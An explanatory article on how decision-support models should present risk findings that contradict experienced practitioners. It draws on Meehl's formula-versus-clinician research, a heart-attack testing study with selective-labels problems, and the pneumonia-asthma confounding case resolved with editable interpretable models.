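# How AI should present findings that contradict experienced practitioners' priorities

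## Why data and experienced practitioners disagree

Hospitals, police forces and child-protection agencies use statistical systems to help decide which people and places need attention first. These systems use past records to estimate how likely a bad outcome is in each case. The practitioner (the doctor, police officer or social worker making the decision) sees the estimate and can choose whether to follow it. That choice is difficult when the system produces a contradicting finding, which ranks cases or actions differently than the practitioner would.

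In an invented example, an emergency doctor has one free monitored bed and two patients who could use it, a man of 45 with severe stomach pain and a woman of 78 who fainted at home and now feels better. The doctor wants to give the man the bed. The hospital's system estimates his chance of needing intensive care within a day at 5% and hers at 12%, and recommends giving her the bed.

The doctor may be making a mistake, because a patient who feels better is easy to overlook when another is in severe pain. The hospital's records may cover thousands of patients like this woman, and more of them may have got worse overnight than the doctor would guess from remembering a few dozen.

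Or the doctor may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. Perhaps the woman's daughter told the doctor that her mother had skipped two meals and stood up too fast, and nobody entered that in the record.

The 12% may also be a data artifact, a misleading pattern produced by the way people recorded, selected or acted on the data. Suppose this hospital used to move every patient over 75 who had fainted to intensive care for the night because the ordinary wards had too few nurses. The system's predictions would then reflect an old staffing rule. In one real set of pneumonia data, asthma seemed to protect patients because hospitals had treated asthmatics more intensively.

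The doctor sees the same two numbers in all three situations, so the doctor cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one applies. The doctor's confidence is little help, since people can also feel sure when they are wrong. The system's track record may not help either, because a system that has learned the staffing rule will score well if the hospital measures accuracy by counting transfers to intensive care. The explanations can also overlap, as when a doctor underrates fainting in old people generally but is still right about this woman. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the doctor knows that the record omits, how the recorded outcome came about, and what happened to earlier patients when the doctor and the system disagreed.

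### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a specialist makes an informal judgment, while statistical prediction applies a fixed rule to past rates. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the statistical method did at least as well in every one.

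A 1943 study compared college counselors' predictions of incoming students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors had both of those, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

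In 1996 Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies that compared a formula's predictions with those of human judges, including doctors, psychologists, social workers and parole boards. They treated one side as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the humans were more accurate in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. In most of the studies the humans had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the humans. Experience made little or no difference to how well the humans did.

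Given that record, there is a serious possibility that an experienced practitioner is wrong when a sound system disagrees with them. The record also suggests that extra facts are often worth less than they seem to the person who has them.

Part of the result follows from the way researchers keep score, as Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues. Suppose an evaluator records 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it does not, penalizes each prediction *p* by its squared distance from that number, and averages the penalties. Among patients with identical records, let a fraction *q* have the bad outcome. The average penalty for giving all of them the prediction *p* is

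*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For anyone who sees only the record, then, the best prediction is the group's own rate, and counting past cases is the natural way to estimate it. A clinician who works from the same record can at best tie.

The proof allows for facts that are not in the record. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should predict that he will stay home. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such facts. He asked only that someone count how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different, and ignore them if they still do worse than the table. A hospital could do this by recording the reason each time a doctor departs from the system's advice and later checking what happened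 to the patient.

Recht also says the statistical advantage holds only when a question has a few possible answers, a machine can read the data, and the future resembles the past. Prediction rules become less accurate as populations change, and medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they stop working well.

Another limit matters more for contradicting findings. These comparisons score both the formula and the practitioner against the recorded outcome. In the invented hospital, the formula would beat the doctor at predicting transfers to intensive care, but the woman still would not need the bed. Meehl's evidence is therefore about practitioner error and private information, and hardly about data artifacts.

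### When experience earns trust

Averages over 136 studies do not settle whether a particular doctor is worth listening to about a particular kind of patient. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposing camps, tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that, to their surprise, they agreed on most points.

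"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" sets two conditions for trusting a practitioner's intuition. There must be stable links between the cues a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could identify babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers questioned them closely about specific incidents, they found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A system built on laboratory results would have lacked those cues, so a nurse who disagreed with it would have had information it didn't, even if she could not at first put it into words.

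Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

They add that expertise is usually uneven, so the same person can be skilled at one task and poor at a related one. The conditions therefore apply to individual judgments more than to whole professions, as three jobs show.

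An emergency doctor who treats a patient with collapsing blood pressure has good cues to go on and sees within minutes whether the treatment worked. A doctor who sends a patient home often doesn't get that feedback. If the patient gets worse two days later, they may go to another hospital or see another doctor, and the one who made the decision may never hear of it. The doctor in the invented example therefore has good grounds for trusting an impression that someone is in trouble right now, but weaker grounds for trusting a forecast about tomorrow.

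A patrol officer facing an angry man outside a bar also learns quickly whether talking has calmed him down. It is much harder to learn from experience which streets need patrols next month. Officers are in a position much like the typhoid doctor's, because they find offenses where they patrol, which seems to confirm the belief that sent them there. They also can't see the burglaries that a passing patrol car prevented.

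A child-protection screener decides, from a phone call and some records, whether to send an investigator to a family. If the screener closes the case, they may hear nothing more unless somebody calls again. If an investigator goes and the child stays safe, it is hard to know whether the visit helped or the child was safe all along. Harm may also take months or years to come to light. This makes it hard for screeners to get better at predicting harm through experience, though they may well learn a good deal about callers, local services and how to read a file.

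When practitioners get poor feedback, the system often lacks the same information, so its findings should not automatically take priority. If nobody finds out what happened to the families that screeners turned away, a model cannot be trained on those outcomes either. An agency can fill some of these gaps by linking records across years and institutions, which a screener cannot do from memory. If it has not done so, the screener's judgment and the system's findings may both be guesses.

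### Too much reliance and too little

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Some overrides are right, as when a doctor knows about a patient's skipped meals that are missing from the data, so a low override rate is not necessarily good. Practitioners can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias means following a system's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. Kahneman and Klein link it to people becoming passive and less watchful once an algorithm makes the decisions. Algorithm aversion means giving a system's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

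The evidence is mixed on the common assumption that people are normally averse to algorithms. The 2015 experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name showed that people turn away from an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that participants in those experiments liked the algorithm's judgment at least as well as a human's before they had seen any mistakes.

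Logg and colleagues measured how far people move toward advice, as a percentage of the distance between their first answer and the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Participants who believed the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The pattern was the same for forecasts about pop songs and romantic attraction. When the researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result for romantic attraction, the academics on average expected the reverse.

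People's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Given a choice of whose estimate would set their bonus, 88% picked an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% picked it over themselves.

The researchers then asked 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public to make the weight estimate and to forecast Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyberattack, and the timing of Brexit. The professionals relied little on advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Three forecasts are too few to support a firm conclusion about experts, and one piece of advice was badly off, giving a 12% chance to sanctions that did happen. The professionals were also not forecasting their own cases, where they might have had information the algorithm lacked.

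Still, they also discounted human advice, which suggests that the cause was confidence in themselves more than dislike of machines. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a study of fact-checking, where people under-responded to AI predictions mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists, too, partly underweighted AI predictions relative to their own reading. If self-confidence is the usual cause, showing practitioners how their own past calls turned out may help more than giving them more detail about how good the system is.

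Experience can also help people judge advice, which the forecasting experiment had little chance to show. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury had corporate IT support workers solve technical problems with and without a tool that listed likely solutions. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. Novices often could not tell whether its suggestions were right. The most experienced workers were best able to tell, but they still turned down correct advice. In interviews, they said they had better knowledge of the systems than the tool offered, and that they had to answer for whatever went wrong.

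Both kinds of mistake can come from a single habit. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose the doctor puts the woman's risk at 4%, sees the system's 12%, and settles on 8%. A doctor who has heard about the skipped meals should stay much closer to 4%, while one who knows only what is in the record should usually move most of the way to 12%.

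The value of an AI's advice also depends on the information behind it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who has private information and receives an AI recommendation. In the model, the recommendation's value depends largely on what the AI adds to what the person already knows. For example, an AI that has read the same chart as the doctor offers an opinion that is only partly independent.

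### Noticing, believing and acting

How the hospital presents its 12% can affect whether the doctor notices the finding, believes it, and acts on it. Doctors do some of these without the others more often than one might expect.

Whether a doctor notices a finding depends mostly on when and where it appears. Even an accurate number can't affect a bed assignment if the doctor sees it after assigning the bed. The doctor may also not read the number if it arrives among thirty other alerts.

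Logg and colleagues measured belief, by checking whether people changed their own estimates. But people can believe an answer and still not act on it. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stuck with a gut feeling while admitting that another answer was more likely to be correct. For Allen and Choudhury's veterans, part of the obstacle was accountability, which a clearer chart would not have removed. *AI aversion or appreciation? (2025)*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that a preference for AI over humans is stronger in people's reported attitudes than in their behavior. Doctors' praise for a tool in a survey is therefore weak evidence that it has changed anyone's care. Conversely, a doctor who thinks the 12% figure is nonsense may follow it anyway, because following the system is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

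Making doctors more likely to notice, believe and act on a finding helps only when the finding is right. If the 12% reflects an old staffing rule, a bigger alert puts the wrong patient in the bed sooner. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means adopting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do that, the doctor needs some way to tell which explanation applies. Two short notes beside the number would help a lot here: that it predicts transfer to intensive care rather than getting worse, and that the system had no account from the family of how the woman came to faint.

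## Heart attack testing in emergency rooms

Old records can sometimes show whether a doctor or a model was right about a group of patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used them to study a common emergency-room decision, whether to test someone for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict what a test would find, then looked for groups of patients where the doctors' choices did not match its predictions. They checked what had happened to these patients afterwards rather than assuming that the doctors were wrong.

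In the study, a heart attack means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. It can cause chest pain, or only nausea or a mild squeezing feeling, much like acid reflux. Doctors who suspect a blockage start with two cheap checks: an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Neither can confirm a blockage. That requires catheterization, in which a cardiologist guides an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes x-rays. The cardiologist can open any blockage during the procedure with a small metal tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, in which staff monitor the heart while it works hard. In the study, "testing" means catheterization or a stress test.

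The data came from 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, because a stent might do them little good. Doctors ordered tests in 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery.

The model used 16,405 pieces of information about each patient, including age, past diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom a nurse recorded on arrival. It had no information from later in the visit, such as the ECG, the physical examination or that day's blood tests. The researchers trained it on three-quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest.

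The model estimated the chance that a test would lead to a stent or surgery within ten days. These recorded treatments are a fairly good proxy for the outcome that matters, a blockage, because cardiologists see the blockage on the x-ray before they treat it. In a 2023 talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer contrasted this approach with the common practice of training medical AI on doctors' own judgments, which teaches a model to repeat their mistakes.

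### Tests that rarely found anything

The researchers sorted the tested patients by predicted risk and divided them into five equal groups. They then applied the same cutoffs to the untested patients to see how often doctors tested people at each level of risk.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to a stent or surgery | Cost per year of life gained | Share of patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
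| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Middle | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Testing looks worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life gained, but many of the tests did almost no good. At a limit of $150,000 per year of life gained, a common cutoff in health economics, 62% of the tests cost too much for what they achieved.

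The cost figures depend on how much stents help. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume, from clinical trials, that timely treatment prevents 25% of the harm from a blockage. If it prevents 30%, testing the lowest-risk group still costs more than $1 million per year of life. Some cardiologists may put in stents that patients don't need. That would make testing look more useful than it is, so it can't explain why testing low-risk patients looks so expensive for the benefit.

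The doctors who tested patients in the lowest-risk group had seen those patients and their ECGs, but only about one test in 90 led to treatment. Any information only the doctors had was therefore, on average, a poor guide to whom to test, though a particular patient could still have had a sign that justified the test.

### Patients without a test result

The model's risk estimates also conflicted with doctors' decisions not to test some patients. Doctors left more than 60% of the highest-risk group untested, though 42.9% of the tests they did run in that group led to treatment. That rate may not apply to the untested patients, since nobody knows what their tests would have found, so it doesn't by itself establish that doctors missed many heart attacks.

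This is the problem of selective labels, in which researchers know the outcome only for cases that people chose to act on. Research on bail decisions has the same problem, since nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial.

Suppose 100 patients arrive with identical records. The doctor examines them all and tests the 20 who are gray and sweating, with worrying ECGs. Ten of those 20 have a blockage. Among the other 80, who look well, two have a blockage that nobody finds. The model can't distinguish between the 100 patients and has test results only for the 20, so it gives everyone with such a record a 50% risk. That implies 40 blockages among the 80 untested patients, when there are really two.

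In symbols, let *X* be what the record contains. The model estimates

Pr(blockage | *X*, tested),

while a doctor deciding about an untested patient needs to know

Pr(blockage | *X*, not tested).

These are equal only if, among patients with the same record, the doctor's choice of whom to test is unrelated to the patients' risk. The better doctors are at using what they see, the more the model overstates the risk for patients they don't test. Adding more patients of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate of 50% more precise.

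The error was large in the real data too. Among the patients the researchers held back for checking, doctors found 266 blockages. Taken at face value, the model implied about 2,700 more among untested high-risk patients. A similar calculation in an appendix to *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021) implies that doctors missed 91.6% of all heart attacks. In studies from before testing became widespread, emergency departments missed between 2% and 11%.

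About 29% of patients had an ECG on file, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer could directly check one piece of information that doctors had and the original model didn't. Among tested patients with the same predicted risk, those with one worrying ECG pattern were about 25 percentage points more likely to need treatment. Doctors were already testing patients with that pattern more often. In a new model that included the ECG, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for every untested patient in the highest-risk group. The new model was also trained on what later happened to untested patients, so the ECG may not account for the whole drop. Either way, the original predictions were too high to show to a doctor deciding about an untested patient.

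### Following the untested patients

Nobody can go back and test those patients, so the researchers counted the deaths, cardiac arrests and other dangerous heart rhythms, and late-diagnosed heart attacks among them over the next 30 days. If the doctors had good reason to think these patients were safe, such events should have been rare.

Among all untested patients, 1.1% had one of these events. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk is above 2%, so leaving most people untested was reasonable. But among the 0.9% of untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 8.3% had an event.

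Billing records can exaggerate illness because hospitals can charge more for serious diagnoses. The researchers therefore counted a late heart attack only if a troponin test confirmed heart damage, and they took deaths from Social Security records. They probably missed some heart attacks, since their count would not include those treated at the unaffiliated hospital two blocks away.

The doctors might also have known that these patients were at risk but thought them too frail for an invasive procedure. Doctors who suspect a heart attack in a frail patient still order an ECG and a troponin test, because the results affect drugs and monitoring. So the researchers looked at high-risk patients who had not had these checks. Events followed in 4.3% of those without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin test, which suggests that doctors had overlooked the danger. The troponin result is firmer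 than the ECG result. In a similar breakdown in the appendix, the rate for patients without an ECG was 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 2%.

These figures still don't show that a test would have helped. People with long medical histories are more likely to die of many things, and a stent prevents only some of those deaths. To measure the benefit, the researchers needed to compare similar patients who had different chances of getting a test.

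### Shifts that tested more

Staff schedules provided that comparison. Patients don't choose which nurses are at the front desk when they arrive, but those nurses can affect whether the doctor orders a test. For example, one nurse may tell the doctor that a patient is sweating, while another may blame the weather and not mention it. This makes the schedule a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign similar people to different treatment much as a randomized trial would. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients across 3,951 shifts, adjusting for the hour, the day, the time of year and predicted risk.

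On average, more testing made no detectable difference to patients' health. But in the highest-risk group, the death rate over the next year was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower on shifts with the most testing than on shifts with the least. This is the study's best evidence that doctors were missing patients who would have benefited from a test. If the high predictions had come only from selective labels, extra tests should not have saved lives.

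The size of the benefit is much less certain. The estimate is only about twice its standard error, and it looks too big. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on high-testing shifts and 5.8% on low-testing ones. If those 26.5 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.6 deaths, about one test in ten saved a life. The researchers' cost calculation implies a rate closer to one in 50. It assumes that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm, and only 43% of tests in this group led to treatment.

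Patients on different shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, so high-testing shifts probably did not just have healthier patients. But an alert front-desk team may help in other ways, such as by getting a very sick person seen sooner. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that such help should also have benefited patients at low risk of a blockage, and it did not. This only partly answers the objection, because alertness probably matters most for the sickest patients.

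Even on high-testing shifts, doctors left about two-thirds of the highest-risk patients untested, so comparing shifts doesn't show what testing those patients would do. For that reason, Baicker and Obermeyer (2022) write in *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care* that "we cannot recommend testing all high-risk patients." A doctor may have information that the model lacks, such as a bruise on the patient's chest that explains the pain.

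Estimates of how many tests doctors should add therefore vary widely. If hospitals only raised testing of the highest-risk group to the rate on high-testing shifts, the total number of tests would rise by 15.6%. The researchers' upper estimate is 99.5%, but that figure depends on the assumption that tests would be as useful for untested patients as they were for tested ones, so it is subject to the same problem of selective labels.

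### Why doctors misjudged the risk

Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of models with increasing numbers of variables to see how doctors judged risk. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted which tests would lead to treatment used 224. Doctors gave most of the 49 variables roughly the right weight, but the additional risk information in the larger model had no detectable effect on whom they tested.

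Chest pain was an exception to the sensible weighting, as doctors relied on it too much. At the same predicted risk, they were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients who complained of it. Chest pain is hard to ignore, and it is the symptom people most associate with heart attacks. The association seems to matter more than how noticeable the symptom is, because symptoms not typical of heart attacks had much less influence on doctors. Doctors gave too little weight to old laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

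These explanations are more tentative than the finding that doctors make errors. The study can use only recorded variables, so a doctor who relies heavily on an ECG or on how a patient looks may appear to be using a simple formula. A doctor may also learn details that the words "chest pain" in a record leave out, such as how the pain started and where it spreads. Consistent with this, the appendix shows that tested patients with chest pain were about 3 percentage points more likely to need treatment than the model predicted.

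Experience seemed to help a little. Doctors with more years of practice tested fewer patients and matched their tests to risk somewhat better. Grove and Meehl, by contrast, found that experience made little or no difference. The comparison between more and less experienced doctors wasn't controlled, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Harms of testing and evidence from other hospitals

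Testing can harm patients. Catheterization can damage arteries and kidneys and cause strokes. The researchers' cost calculation includes strokes, at a rate of about 0.4% of catheterized patients, but leaves out harm from radiation, for which they found no credible estimate. The comparison between shifts accounts for harm better because it counts deaths from any cause. Patients with the lowest predicted risk did slightly worse on high-testing shifts. Needless tests may have harmed some of them, or the shifts may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure.

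The choice of test matters as well. In the appendix, stress tests cost more than $460,000 per year of life gained even in the highest-risk group, compared with about $40,000 for catheterization. Advice to "test" a high-risk patient could therefore lead a doctor to order a stress test, which has little value for its cost.

One hospital may be unusual, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by people on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people. By the same cost limit, 52.6% of tests were not worth doing, and doctors should have added tests equal to at least 17.9% of the total. But insurance claims contain no ECGs or troponin results, so the researchers could not confirm diagnoses or tell which untested patients had worried their doctors. They also had no shift times, so they could not repeat the natural experiment.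 The Medicare data are therefore much stronger evidence that doctors test too many low-risk patients than that they miss high-risk ones.

### Trials with doctors

Past records can't show whether doctors would act on such predictions, or whether doing so would help patients. Baicker and Obermeyer said in 2022 that a randomized trial of the algorithm was under way. The US National Bureau of Economic Research describes a planned trial, HeartSpot, that will use a similar model in emergency departments. No results seem to have come out yet.

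RAPIDx AI, a large trial in South Australia, tested a different system (European Society of Cardiology, 2024). Emergency doctors at six hospitals received AI advice on interpreting troponin results, while six other hospitals carried on as usual. Among 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem, 26.0% of those in the AI hospitals died of heart disease, had a heart attack or had an unplanned return to the hospital for heart trouble within six months, compared with 26.4% in the other hospitals. The advice therefore made no clear difference to patients' health.

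The AI did change what doctors ordered. Among patients the AI judged not to have had the type of heart attack that catheterization helps, 5% had the procedure in the AI hospitals, compared with 9.4% elsewhere. Patients whom the AI hospitals sent home did not have more deaths or heart attacks in the next month, so doctors can apparently cut some procedures on AI advice without causing obvious harm. Medicom, a medical publisher, reports a later analysis that left out 165 patients with a type of heart attack for which the algorithm may be less useful. In the remaining patients, the rate of heart attack or death from heart disease was 19% lower with the AI. A new trial needs to confirm that result, because the researchers were exploring the data after the main result had shown no clear benefit. The trial also can't show whether AI helps doctors find heart attacks that nobody suspects, because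 everyone in it had already had a troponin test.

An accurate prediction can also have almost no effect. In the MARS-ED trial in the Netherlands, doctors saw a score for the patient's risk of death after making a first assessment and a preliminary plan. The score separated high-risk from low-risk patients well, but doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients, according to ReachMD, a medical news outlet. They may have seen the score too late for it to have much influence. A general risk of death also gives a doctor little idea of what to do differently, whereas a predicted blockage points to a particular test.

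### What a message to the doctor could claim

When a doctor plans to test a low-risk patient, the evidence supports a fairly direct message: "About 1 in 90 tested patients at this level of predicted risk later needed a stent or surgery." The number comes from the results of patients whom doctors had chosen to test, so it already accounts for doctors' usual reasons for testing. The doctor can still order the test if there is an unusual reason to test this patient.

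For a high-risk patient whom the doctor does not plan to test, the message should not include the 43% figure, because it comes from patients whom doctors had picked out as worrying. It could instead say what happened to untested patients: "Among untested patients with the highest predicted risk, about 8 in 100 had a heart attack or cardiac arrest, or died, within 30 days. This figure does not account for today's ECG, examination or blood tests." If the doctor has not ordered an ECG and a troponin test, the message could suggest them, because they are cheap and safe and would provide much of the information the model lacks.

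The evidence would not support telling the doctor that this patient needs catheterization, or that a test would cut the patient's risk of death by a third. It also would not support saying that the doctor made a mistake, because the study found errors across groups of patients and this doctor may have seen the bruise. A general reminder to test less could do harm, because on low-testing shifts doctors tested fewer patients at every level of risk, including those who stood to gain most from a test.

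Before showing anyone the numbers, a hospital would also have to check them against its own recent patients' records. The original records end in 2015, and many hospitals now use more sensitive troponin tests, which may catch some of the heart attacks that doctors used to miss.

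## Pneumonia patients with asthma

Unlike the heart attack data, which had no test results for untested patients, pneumonia records show whether every patient lived or died, but only under the treatment that patient received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how models trained on such records learned to associate asthma with low risk.

An American project in the mid-1990s aimed to cut costs by treating low-risk pneumonia patients at home. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die. One dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. One program produced readable if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so a system that followed this rule might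 have sent home people whom doctors would admit at once.

Past pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors offered an explanation. Hospitals had probably admitted most asthma patients immediately, some of them straight to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing, so they probably sought help sooner. Fast, aggressive care then lowered their death rate. This is confounding by treatment, in which patients with a certain trait receive different care and a model with no record of that care attributes its benefit to the trait.

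### How treatment can reverse a risk

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. In this invented example, asthma doubles the risk of death on an ordinary ward, from 10% to 20%. Intensive care lowers the risk to 5% for patients with asthma and 4% for the rest. The doctors know asthma is dangerous, so they give most of the intensive care places to patients who have it.

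| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on ordinary wards | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| Without asthma | 4 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 94 of 1,000 (9.4%) |

Patients with asthma do worse in either place, yet fewer of them die overall. A model that knows who has asthma, but not where each patient was treated, will estimate

Pr(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065,

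which is an average over the care the doctors chose. A doctor deciding whether an asthma patient can do without intensive care needs the risk on an ordinary ward, which is 0.20.

If the hospital now fills its 1,000 intensive care places in order of predicted risk, all of them go to patients without asthma, and 40 of those patients die. The asthma patients all go to ordinary wards, where 200 die. Total deaths rise from 159 to 240.

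### Why accuracy tests miss the error

The invented model would pass the usual tests. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It predicts that 6.5% of asthma patients will die, and 6.5% do. A safer model that gave asthma patients the 20% risk they would face on an ordinary ward would fail the calibration test, because far fewer than 20% of the asthma patients in the hospital's records died.

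Checking calibration separately for each group of patients wouldn't reveal the problem with asthma patients, because the prediction fits their records exactly. It does catch other errors. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns 50 people a risk of 80%, which is the right average, but the true rate is 90% for the 40 women and 40% for the 10 men. Checking the men separately would expose that mistake.

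The real models also did well on test data. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a set of rules that classed 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk. Only 15 of those 1,521 died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. However, all of these patients had been in a hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that using the rules to send people home meant assuming that patients who did well in the hospital would do no worse outside it, and they planned to check this with data on outpatients.

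*A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) reports such a check for another rule. Researchers derived the rule from data on 14,199 inpatients, then tested it on groups that included 2,287 people treated in the hospital or at home. Of those 2,287 people, 1,575 fell into the rule's three lowest-risk classes, and seven of them died. This is better evidence that low-risk patients can stay home, though doctors had still chosen whom to treat at home and presumably picked people who looked well.

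Monitoring a model after a hospital adopts it is not a reliable safeguard either. In the invented hospital, staff would eventually notice asthma patients dying at three times the predicted rate. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate. In its hypothetical example, a cancer center predicts six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors lose the treatment, although their tumors respond to it best. They die sooner, so the model appears to separate short from long survivors even better.

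Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a simplified setting in which doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed treatment only for patients to whom treatment makes no difference. Useful and harmful models should therefore both lose some calibration. To tell them apart, the researchers recommend giving a random group of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

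As Caruana points out, the original prediction is still useful to an insurer deciding how much money to set aside, because the insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will survive under the usual care. But it is dangerous for a doctor to use the prediction to decide who needs that care.

### Why the researchers set the neural network aside

The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, whose many internal weights are hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each factor. On the 14,199-patient dataset the network was ahead by only about 0.02. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning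 methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, likewise found little difference between eight models on those patients. When each model picked out between 10% and 60% of patients as likely survivors, the error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The loss in accuracy from giving up the network therefore depended heavily on the data.

The researchers could have repaired the asthma error in the network, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. They were more worried about errors they had not found. If hospitals had also treated pregnant women aggressively, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective, and nobody would have known. The team had discovered the asthma problem only because someone was training a readable model on the same data. They chose logistic regression for use with patients. It also rated asthma as protective, but a person could find the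 weight and change it.

Caruana considers deleting asthma from the data a poor fix because the records also list wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a model could still pick up part of the effect through them. He recommends keeping the variable during training, then editing what the model has learned about it.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with a generalized additive model. It computes a patient's risk as a sum:

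log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

Each *f* is a curve or a pair of bars on a graph that shows how much a factor raises or lowers the total. The curves can bend, so the model can capture a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. The pneumonia model had 46 such terms, plus 10 for pairs of factors such as age and cancer. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so on this dataset the researchers did not have to give up accuracy to get a model they could read.

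The asthma term was easy to spot. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), a more recent analysis of the same patients, estimates that asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death. That would lower a patient's predicted risk from 10% to about 8.2%, and setting the term to zero would return it to 10%.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe GAM Changer, a tool they built for redrawing the curves by hand. A physician and three researchers used it to make that edit, removing the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. They called the change conservative because the true effect on untreated patients may well be harmful. Setting the effect to zero was safer than keeping the value the model had learned, but zero was not based on a measurement either.

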